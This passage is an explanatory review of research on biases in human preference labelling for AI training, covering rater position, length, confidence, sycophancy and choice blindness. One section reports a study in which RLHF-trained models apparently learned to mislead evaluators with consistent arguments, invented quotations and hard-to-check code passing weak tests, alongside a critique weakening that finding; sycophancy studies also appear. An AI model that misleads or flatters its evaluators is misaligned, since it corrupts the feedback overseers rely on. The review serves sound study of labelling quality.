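If people judge others' bias better than their own, a second person might catch bias that raters miss when they reflect on their own views. In *PairWise*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues built a labelling system on that principle. The system draws on psychological research suggesting that people may judge with less bias when they must answer to someone whose identity they know and who they accept has a right to question them.

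PairWise shows two workers the same social media post at the same time. Each decides whether the post is political, picks the guidelines that apply and writes a reason. Each can see the other's mouse movements and answers in real time, along with a profile that may include the other's political orientation. The pair moves on when both have answered.

The researchers planned to compare three social versions of the system with a non-social remedy, and to vary whether partners were anonymous or could see each other's politics. The rationale for PairWise is plausible, but the paper describes the experiment as under way and gives no results. One risk is that a worker who sees her partner's answer before giving her own may copy it, or that one who knows her partner's politics may soften her answer to avoid a quarrel. Either would make the two agree more without making them less biased. It might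 be safer to have each worker commit to an answer before seeing her partner's.

The closest experimental evidence, from Duan, Ho and Yin's *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, is discouraging. They ran two sets of randomised experiments in which workers interacted. Whether contact between workers with different perspectives reduced bias depended on the task, and there was no conclusive evidence that it reduced bias more than contact between like-minded workers.

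In a 2023 experiment by Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, politically mixed teams did better than uniform ones, but team members worked separately and the researchers combined their answers later. The researchers counted a post as political if at least one member said so. Under this rule, the odds of being right were more than twice as high for mixed teams as for uniform teams.

There are two reasons to be careful with that figure. First, the analysis didn't adjust for team size. Some teams had three members and others two, and a larger team is more likely both to be mixed and to include someone who says yes. Second, the results are hard to reconcile with the rule that one yes is enough. Under that rule, a team should catch at least as many political posts as its members do separately, but the paper reports that individuals caught about 68% of them and teams only 35% to 41%.

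### Writing down where a judgement comes from

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried a method they call reflexive annotating, in which raters disclose and question how their social position and experience affect their judgements. They want each rater's perspective on the record, and consider removing it both impossible and undesirable.

The researchers recruited 30 people through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Participants first wrote down their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had helped or harmed them in areas such as work and education. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for skincare products. Finally, they highlighted passages in each advertisement that seemed fair or unfair, linked each passage to one or more parts of their identity, and explained the connection. Five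 of the 30 also gave an hour-long interview.

Participants drew on different parts of their identity for different judgements. One Black woman read the job advertisement as a woman and objected to its mention of a male-dominated executive team. She read the skincare advertisement as a Black person and thought it implied that non-white skin was inferior. A fixed demographic profile would have listed both facts about her without showing which one mattered to which judgement. Other participants imagined experiences they hadn't had. One man said he had never lost out to a preference for women in hiring, but could easily imagine being upset by it.

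Several became more aware of what they didn't know. A white man said he had trouble relating to the experiences of ethnic minorities, and the woman who had objected to both advertisements wrote that she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people.

The clearest change of mind came from a participant who first called the job advertisement "very fair". On reflection, she noticed that it required native English, which would exclude bilingual people who spoke the language perfectly. Participants gave their ratings before this final reflection, so the data would contain both her "very fair" and her written reason to doubt it. A developer who wants reflection to improve labels should ask for it before the rating, or let raters revise.

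The explanations weren't always usable. One participant highlighted "exclusive" and wrote only that the text used the word, so a developer couldn't know whether she approved. Another made an argument about low incomes but filed it under gender. A third said the promise of flawless skin made her feel good because she was unhappy with her own, which is an honest reaction but not really a judgement of fairness.

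The exercise was unpleasant for some participants. One man found it emotional to recall his childhood, a white woman felt guilty about her advantages, and another participant worried about who would see her answers. Others wrote very little, and one explanation was just the word "Women". The researchers interpret some of these responses as people declining to put in more effort or feeling, which seems reasonable for strangers paid £9 an hour.

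The study is good evidence that raters can produce this kind of account, but weaker evidence that producing it changes their judgement. It had no comparison group, and the participant who noticed the language requirement might have noticed it on any second reading, without being asked about her identity. The tool also told people that identity mattered and asked them to link aspects of it to each passage, so it isn't surprising that they did. Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge that some engagement was performative, and they chose texts full of obvious cues about fairness. In an early version of the paper, a skincare advertisement is missing two phrases that participants quote from it, so it is hard to be sure what they read.

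Cost is another obstacle. Participants spent an average of 32 minutes on two short texts, time worth about £4.80. The Gemini rater who had 15 minutes for each task wouldn't have had time for this. Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving the exercise for high-stakes or morally complicated cases, and they warn that personal details could identify a rater when combined, even under a pseudonym. A developer therefore needs a definite use for the explanations before collecting them, especially since ordinary reward-model training doesn't use them.

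### What the task designer can do

Every method so far, except perhaps PairWise, relies on the rater to do something extra. Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, put the work on the person who designs the task. They adapted a list of twelve questions that Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony had written for business decisions. Their own example is a task in which workers decide which products are relevant to a search for "paella pan". For AI answers, the questions might look like this:

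| Bias | What the designer should ask |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | Could raters gain by favouring some answers, or by rushing? |
| Affect heuristic | Could raters' liking for a subject sway them? |
| Groupthink | Can raters see how other people judged the answer? |
| Salience | Does one answer stand out for an irrelevant reason? |
| Confirmation bias | Do raters arrive with firm ideas about the topic? |
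| Availability bias | Does the prompt involve people or ideas that invite stereotypes? |
| Anchoring | Could one answer become the reference point for the next? |
| Halo effect | Could an irrelevant detail colour the whole judgement? |
| Sunk cost | Do raters know at the start how long the task takes? |
| Overconfidence | Could raters overestimate their knowledge, for example of tax law? |
| Disaster neglect | Do raters know what may follow if they take on unsuitable work? |
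| Loss aversion | Do raters have reason to fear that they won't get paid? |

A rater could ask herself a few of these questions, especially those about firm ideas, stereotypes and overconfidence. Others concern things she can't change through introspection, such as whether the screen displays the majority's vote or whether the client pays on time. Asking the question about groupthink would also have revealed the main weakness of PairWise.

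Draws and colleagues recommend going through the list before collecting any data, while the task is still easy to change. A designer who finds a likely bias can then change the task, measure the bias, or at least describe it for whoever uses the data later. For example, to measure whether workers favour products they like, the designer can ask how much they like each one and compare that with their labels. For political prompts, the designer can ask raters their opinions after they have finished, as Hube and colleagues did, and see whether supporters and opponents of a policy label the same answers differently. This doesn't require anyone to recognise their own bias, a considerable advantage given the blind spot.

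The checklist helps more with finding problems than with judging how serious they are. Draws and colleagues know of no standard tests for particular biases in this kind of work, so each designer must decide what counts as evidence. They reviewed crowdsourcing studies from one conference series between 2018 and 2020 and found that such biases could often have affected the workers, but that researchers rarely considered them.

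### A reflection note on rent control

Suppose a user asks whether their city should introduce rent control, and the guidelines call for a fair account of the main arguments. Answer A explains vividly how a cap would protect tenants, and puts landlords' objections down to greed. Answer B is duller, but it covers both the protection for tenants and the worry that a cap would discourage building. The rater is a tenant whose rent rose by a fifth last year, and she immediately prefers A. Before choosing, she writes a short note:

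> I rent, and my rent went up by a fifth last year, so I wanted A to win. I've never been a landlord and don't know much about building costs. If A had called tenants greedy for wanting a cap, I would have marked it down. The guideline requires a fair account of both sides, and only B gives one. A is better on what tenants gain, but that doesn't make up for the insult. I choose B.

The most useful sentence is the one that swaps the two sides. It asks the rater to imagine the same fault aimed at people like her and consider whether she would give the same mark. She then doesn't have to judge whether she feels biased, a judgment the blind spot makes unreliable. Knowing that she rents is useful mainly because it helps her choose which swap to try.

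Swapping sides works for judging tone and how much space each argument gets. It works less well for facts, because the evidence may favour one side. If A said that rents had fallen in a particular city after a cap and B denied it, the rater would need to look up the figures rather than treat the two claims as equally good.

The note would be different if the developer had asked which answer she herself would rather receive, and why. She could then choose A and write that she is a tenant facing a steep rent increase, that she wanted someone to take her side, and that a landlord would probably see it differently. Both labels would be honest, but if a developer dropped the notes and combined the two labels in one dataset, they would cancel out, and the reward model would learn to score a fair answer and a partisan one equally.

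## Comparing two answers: the biases of a single judgement

Once a rater knows which standard to apply and has thought about her own views, she still has to read two answers and choose one. Suppose a user cooks pasta at a cabin 2,500 metres up and finds that it takes ages. The user assumes that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains, and asks how hot it gets. The screen shows answer A on the left:

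> You're absolutely right! Water boils at a higher temperature at altitude, which is why your pasta takes longer.
> - Sea level: 100 °C
> - 2,500 metres: 108.3 °C
> - Why it happens: thin air draws heat away from the pan, so the water has to get hotter before it can boil.
>
> A 2014 survey of alpine kitchens found the same pattern. Enjoy your meal!

Answer B is on the right:

> I think it's the other way round. At 2,500 metres water boils at about 92 °C, and the pasta takes longer to cook in cooler water.

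B is right. A has the physics backwards and its survey is made up, but a rater in a hurry could easily choose it.

Raters tend to rely on what they can see quickly. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers score 900 answers for overall quality, while another group marked particular kinds of error. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Refusals are easy to spot, while facts take work to check, and raters' agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

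One obvious flaw can also affect how raters judge the rest of an answer. The researchers included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked them as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request.

### Position on the screen

A rater who reads from left to right sees the left-hand answer first, and may judge the other by how it differs. Gautam and Srinath warn that raters can give some information too much weight because of when they see it. Beck and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the order of material and the screen layout affected people's labels. Researchers have not yet measured well how much the left-hand answer gains when people compare two chatbot answers.

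A developer can cancel out a bias towards one side, without knowing its size, by randomising which answer appears on the left. Suppose raters choose the left-hand answer 55% of the time when two answers are equally good. If answer A is always on the left, the reward model learns a gap of 0.20 in A's favour on the Bradley–Terry scale. If A is on the left half the time, the effect cancels out. Randomising barely distorts the result when one answer is better, since a true preference of 70% would appear as about 69.8%. To measure the bias, the developer can show the same pair in both orders to different raters and compare the votes.

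### Length and formatting

Before reading either answer, the rater can see that A is longer and has bullet points. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. That doesn't prove raters like length itself, because longer answers often have more content.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate length from content. They asked a language model to lengthen an answer and change nothing else, then to shorten the result, which produced two machine-edited versions that differed mainly in length. They did the same for other features, such as jargon and formatting. For each of these, raters on Prolific compared 100 pairs, with three raters per pair and the majority deciding.

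The majority chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time and the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. But people chose the more structured version about as often as reward models, which chose it in 89.5% of pairs. With so few pairs, each human figure could be off by up to about ten percentage points, but the differences between features are much larger.

Raters evidently dislike padding when they can see a more concise version of the same answer beside it. The raters in this experiment had passed a test for AI rating work and had to write a reason for each choice, so they may have been more careful than most. In ordinary comparisons the two answers also differ in content, so it is harder to tell whether the extra words add anything. Answer A's extra lines look informative because they include a temperature to one decimal place, a mechanism and a survey. A rater who would reject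 obvious padding might still give A credit for them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at existing training data. When only one of two answers was in list form, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. This preference was weaker than in the controlled test, probably because other differences between the answers mattered too.

### Confident tone

Answer A says "absolutely" where B says "I think". To isolate the effect of such differences in tone, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowd workers who didn't know about the instructions marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller set themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

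| Style of answer | Share that crowd workers marked as containing a factual error | Share in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more confident, the researchers found errors more often and the crowd workers found them less often. The cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The crowd workers checked a larger set, and they clearly trusted the confident answers more without good reason. Complicated language had no comparable effect on how many factual errors they reported.

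The researchers told these workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them 60p to check each pair of answers for seven kinds of error. Median pay came to a little over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair, which left little time for looking things up.

Answers that seemed more assertive received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could go in either direction, since a good answer may sound more assured.

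### Familiar wording

Answer A reads like many other chatbot answers, and this may help it too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters tended to prefer the more typically worded of two answers, even when both were equally correct. Zhang's team measured how typical the wording was with a base model, which has only had pre-training. The higher the probability a base model assigns to a text, the more the text resembles what people usually write.

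This preference is called typicality bias. A likely explanation is that people find familiar wording easier to read and mistake that ease for quality. Comparing equally correct answers rules out the simplest alternative, that people prefer typical answers because they are right more often. But typical answers may also be clearer, which would make some of the preference reasonable.

Collecting more labels does not remove this bias, because it is systematic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) links the bias to a loss of variety in trained models, which may tell much the same coffee joke whenever someone asks for one. It describes a workaround called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five coffee jokes with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This can recover some variety from a finished model, but it does not change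 the labels.

### Agreement with the user

Answer A begins by telling the user that they are right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether raters reward this. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict raters' choices from those features, and it correctly predicted 71.3% of the comparisons held back for testing.

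With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% is a difference of 0.24 in log-odds. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so a false answer that agreed with the user was favoured for agreeing but penalised for being false.

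Whether agreement is a fault depends on whether the user is right. If the pasta user had guessed that water boils at a lower temperature, "you're right" would have been the correct reply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

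They applied it to three sets of human choices. The preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of comparisons in Anthropic's data and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers from two models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Excluding these ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

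Much of this preference was for agreement the user deserved. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer was favoured by more than 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. The results varied far more when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter: Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and Anthropic's raters by 3.4, while Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery because raters generally like agreement. However, the comparisons weren't controlled, so the more agreeable answer may have been better or worse in other ways.

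Who wrote the prompt may be part of the explanation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which users rated sycophantic answers to their own prompts as higher in quality and were more willing to use the AI again. Chatbot Arena voters also judge answers to their own prompts. A paid rater reading a stranger's question has less reason to enjoy the flattery. When Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters compared answers to other people's opinionated questions, they chose the more flattering version only about half the time.

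### When the rater can't check

A rater can look up a boiling point in a minute, but many other answers take far longer to check, and the rater may have to judge those mostly by how convincing they sound.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. For each reading question, evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers, using the passage and a model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. For each programming problem, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

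The researchers compared models before and after RLHF. Training barely made the models more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers more often. To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often evaluators accepted wrong answers on problems that the model had failed both before and after training:

| Task and source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
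| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with two simple tests as the reward | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these settings, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because they used their full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, earned twice as much for a correct decision, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

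Before training, a model's response might begin with arguments for one answer and end with arguments for the other, an inconsistency evaluators could easily spot. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and figures were more believable. The trained programming model produced code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which faulty programs often passed.

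Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with how Wen and colleagues had trained the models, and reported them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. The code had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model never received the passage. The model answering the questions therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

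Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave both models the full passage and switched to a newer language model that could handle it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The change of model therefore seems to explain part of the difference. The ICLR version also includes the original researchers' defence that limited information is realistic in human evaluation.

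Chandna and colleagues retried only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Their result considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, although they still consider the risk plausible. It doesn't change the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers when the arguments were consistent and the evidence looked real. A rater in that position does less harm by skipping the task or marking the facts as unchecked, if the interface allows it, than by rewarding the better argument.

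### Checking an AI's label

Some raters check labels that an AI has suggested. Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 participants ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI. Participants had to say whether each figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, so they knew which were wrong.

Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. As the researchers had predicted, they rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer suggestions that were right, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared in an analysis that accounted for participants' backgrounds and the time they spent. The extra work therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to reject suggestions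 without making them less accurate overall, which is still a problem for a developer who is paying them to catch errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects.

The researchers also expected first impressions to matter. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven. Mistaken rejections rose slightly after a bad start, but this may have been chance. People may have judged each table afresh, or arrived with opinions about AI that three examples couldn't change. A task with only ten tables can't show whether trust builds up over a day's work.

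Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of it caught more errors. They also rejected more correct suggestions, but were more accurate overall. However, four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, their mistaken rejections could easily outweigh the extra errors they caught.

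Neither attitude made up for a lack of knowledge. Participants caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

### Telling a bias from a taste

A preference for longer or better-formatted answers isn't always a fault. Someone who asks how a mortgage works may well want the longer answer, and bullet points help a person following a recipe. A preference becomes a bias when it affects what a rater believes about an answer, not just what she wants from it. A rater who chooses a confident answer because she likes plain speaking is expressing a taste. If the confidence also leads her to overlook errors, as it did with Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers, she has misjudged the answer and her label is wrong.

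The same feature can appeal to a rater's taste and bias her judgement. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people's strong preference for structured text was probably a taste, because the content hardly changed. But if bullet points make answer A look better researched than it is, they create a bias. Even a taste may be the rater's alone, and whether it should count depends on whose standard the developer wants her to apply.

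Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose giving less weight to labels that look biased. They multiply the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number, β. When β is close to 0, the formula predicts nearly even odds whatever the scores are, so the label teaches the reward model almost nothing. When β is close to 1, the label counts in the usual way. An AI judge estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, and this sets β:

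β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the chance of bias at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a label with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. The estimated chance of bias depends on which answer the rater chose, so a rater who resists the bias keeps her full weight.

In tests where three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer, the method produced models that chose the unbiased answer more often. The labels were simulated, and the questions were designed to trigger known reasoning errors and each had a best answer. Real comparisons often have no best answer, and the AI judge may have biases of its own. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models acting as judges chose the flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people did. Such a judge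 could overlook flattery, or even discount the judgement of a rater who resisted it.

### Checking answers A and B

The rater comparing the pasta answers can test each of A's advantages separately:

| What favours A | A check that exposes it |
|---|---|
| It is on the left, so she reads it first | Cover A and read B alone |
| It is longer and has bullet points | Reduce each answer to one claim: 108.3 °C or about 92 °C |
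| It says "absolutely" while B says "I think" | Cross out both phrases and compare what is left |
| It sounds like a familiar explanation | Follow it through: hotter water would cook the pasta faster, not slower |
| It agrees with the user | Imagine that the user had guessed the opposite; the boiling point would stay the same |
| It gives an exact figure and cites a survey | Look up the boiling point at 2,500 metres and search for the survey |

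She doesn't need all six. She can follow the explanation through in a few seconds, without an outside source, and see that A can't be right. She can then confirm B's figure by looking up the boiling point.

It helps to look for particular errors before forming an overall opinion. In Hosking and colleagues' study, overall scores reflected particular errors more closely when raters had looked for those errors first. This may partly be because raters wanted to be consistent with what they had just marked, but on a factual question that pushes them towards the right judgement.

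If both answers had given 92 °C, the rater could reasonably have chosen on style. She might have liked A's layout, or preferred B because the user had asked for only one number.

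## Giving reasons for a choice

After choosing an answer, a rater may have to explain the choice in writing, for example that the user wanted only one number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 raters, who had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. Raters could search the internet to check claims but couldn't use a language model.

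A developer may ask raters to explain their choices in the hope that they will take more care. The developer may also want to learn how raters reached those choices, but raters can only report this if they know it themselves.

### What people know about their own choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which passers-by picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

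*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy paper about the stockings, disputes many writers' conclusion that people can't trust introspection about their decisions. It argues that this conclusion confuses a decision with its causes. On that view, a shopper could accurately report comparing the last two pairs and choosing the fourth without knowing why the fourth appealed to her. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a developer much, because the hidden cause is what biases the labels. For example, raters who favour the answer on the left probably won't mention its position in their written reasons.

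Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found that people would explain choices they hadn't made. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting trials in which they mentioned it later, the figure was at most 26%. The researchers called this failure "choice blindness".

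People justified the swapped photographs with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the ones they had chosen. Some of their reasons fit only the swapped face, such as dark hair when the woman they had picked was blonde. Others fit only the original, such as a smile when the face they were now shown was solemn. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that later interviews confirmed that people had missed the swap and hadn't been afraid to mention it.

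### Swapping AI answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick on people comparing AI answers. Fifty participants from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's public preference data. After each of ten comparisons, Wu showed the participant a single answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a justification. On four of these pages, the answer was the one the participant had rejected. The page had no A or B label and didn't show the other answer.

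Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants detected none of their four. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that they hadn't selected that answer, not if they merely criticised it.

Wu then examined which answer each justification described:

| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
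| A reason that fits the original choice | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus's plans, which only the chosen answer contained |
| A reason that fits the swapped answer | 42 (21%) | Praise for a list of steps, which only the rejected answer contained |
| A reason that fits neither in particular | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

Language models sorted the justifications into categories, and people then checked the results. A second round of review moved 13 justifications to a different category, so the boundaries are approximate.

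In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose an answer that traced the name to Venus shining in the morning sky. The next page showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet and described how bright it was, but never explained the name. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information" and repeated the claim about brightness as an example.

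Justifications written after a missed swap were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so a reviewer wouldn't have caught them by looking for hasty or very short explanations.

### How much a missed swap tells a developer

The 91% figure doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because participants made their choices before the swap, and those choices may have been sound. A rater could choose the better answer for a good reason and still fail Wu's test a moment later, and in ordinary rating work nobody swaps the answers.

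Many participants seem to have kept their original reason. Of the 111 justifications that fit one particular answer, 69 fit the answer the participant had originally chosen. Wu interprets these 69 as a sign of implicit memory. But people may simply have decided what to write while comparing the answers, then written it without reading the next page properly, which would have given them little chance of noticing the swap.

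Some participants may also have noticed a swap and kept quiet. Eleven people objected at least once. Nine others never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have taken it for a technical fault, or realized what had happened only later. The remaining 30 people gave no sign of noticing and faced 120 of the 200 swaps. If the other 20 people had noticed every swap they didn't report, the share missed would be 60% rather than 91%. That is unlikely, but the result does depend on people speaking up.

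Which remedy would work depends on whether a rater notices that the wrong answer is on the screen, even if she says nothing. Wu disagrees that this makes a practical difference, because a platform records only the label. But a button for reporting the error would help a rater who notices and doesn't know what to do, and not one who has forgotten which answer she chose.

Forgetting is understandable here because participants read 40 unfamiliar answers to other people's questions, and many of the choices must have been close. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would have produced about 50%. Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with the original raters only about 63% of the time. Someone who slightly preferred one of two mediocre answers has little to remember. In earlier work that Wu cites, researchers reversed people's stated views on moral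 questions, and participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals as they happened. Wu also found that some AI judges were easier to mislead when their preference was weak, but that doesn't establish the same pattern in people.

The sample was also small. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% for the share of swaps that went undetected, but calculates it as if the 200 trials were independent. They came from only 50 people, most of whom missed every swap, so the real uncertainty is greater. Professional rating screens often keep both answers in view, which would probably make a swap much easier to spot.

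The experiment is better evidence about written reasons than about labels. In 42 cases, people gave specific reasons for preferring an answer they had just rejected. A reviewer who saw only the reasons and the answer on the page would have found that they matched. A convincing reason therefore doesn't prove that the rater chose the answer for that reason, or that she chose it at all. It would also be unwise to rely on raters to report a software fault that mixed up their choices. Wu flipped labels on purpose to study how much such a fault would damage a reward model.

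Some datasets of reasons are meant to record why a label is correct, not how anyone chose it. According to *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), dataset makers typically give people the "correct" label and ask them to justify it. In that study, people instead chose their own label and then marked the words that supported it.

### Whether reasons improve judgement

Having to write down a reason can make a choice worse, though it could also improve one, even if the reason is a poor record of the choice. The best-known evidence that it can do harm is a strawberry jam experiment in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), which compared 49 students' ratings of different jams with those of experts. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject.

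The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports a correlation of 0.55 between the jam ratings of students and experts when the students hadn't analysed the jams, and 0.11 when they had given reasons. On this scale, 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

In a second experiment, 243 students considered which courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose, and that judging many attributes can make the options seem more alike than they are.

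A rater who expects to have to defend her choice may rely on a poor criterion because it is easy to name. When comparing two letters of condolence, for example, she may pick the one with bullet points because "It has bullet points" is easier to write than an explanation of why the other letter sounds sincere. Long rating forms may also impair judgment. A rater who has just scored two answers on a dozen scales may no longer see that one of them is clearly better.

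The jam experiment is limited as evidence. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining their views on any of them, so they may have forgotten some of the tastes. The MIT Press Reader mentions five people in an early version of the experiment who gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts. Five people are too few to settle whether forgetting affected the results, but a rater who can reread both answers doesn't have this problem.

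Agreement with experts also isn't always the right measure, since a student who likes runny jam isn't mistaken. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted that a change of attitude after thinking about reasons isn't harmful in itself, and that the new attitude might even be better informed. But they argued that such changes can still have bad consequences, because people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone.

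Asking for written evidence has improved labels in a different kind of task, rating how relevant web pages are to a search topic. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) collected more than 10,000 of these judgements from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some workers gave only a rating. Others also had to copy and paste two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating. Ratings backed by pasted sentences were more reliable, even though the researchers ignored those sentences when they measured the improvement.

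When a second worker used the sentences the first worker had copied to check or correct the first worker's rating, quality rose further for the same total cost. Workers who rated a page accurately tended to copy similar passages, so the researchers could improve the results by dropping ratings whose passages had little in common with anyone else's.

Supplying an excerpt to support a choice added little time for people used to the task. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) reports that workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took an average of 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without it. Beginners may need longer. In an earlier study of film reviews that the paper describes, marking the supporting words doubled the time.

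The researchers' explanation is that finding a believable excerpt for a random rating takes about as much effort as rating honestly. If they are right, requiring an excerpt works mainly by discouraging workers from clicking without reading, and careful raters would gain less from it.

This also helps explain why the jam and web page studies had opposite results. The students tasted the jam whether or not they had to give reasons, so asking for reasons couldn't make them do work they would otherwise have skipped. They also had to explain a feeling, for which many explanations sound plausible. The workers only had to find a passage on the page, and anyone could check whether it supported the rating.

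Most justifications of AI answers lie between the two. "B gives 92 °C, which matches the published figure" is evidence a reviewer can check. "B feels more natural" is closer to the jam example. A developer who asks for "a brief justification" will get both kinds, along with many comments like "Good response. I like it". McDonnell and colleagues asked for excerpts instead, partly because earlier research they cite found that compulsory open-ended comments produced a lot of unhelpful text that was hard to filter out automatically.

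### When to ask

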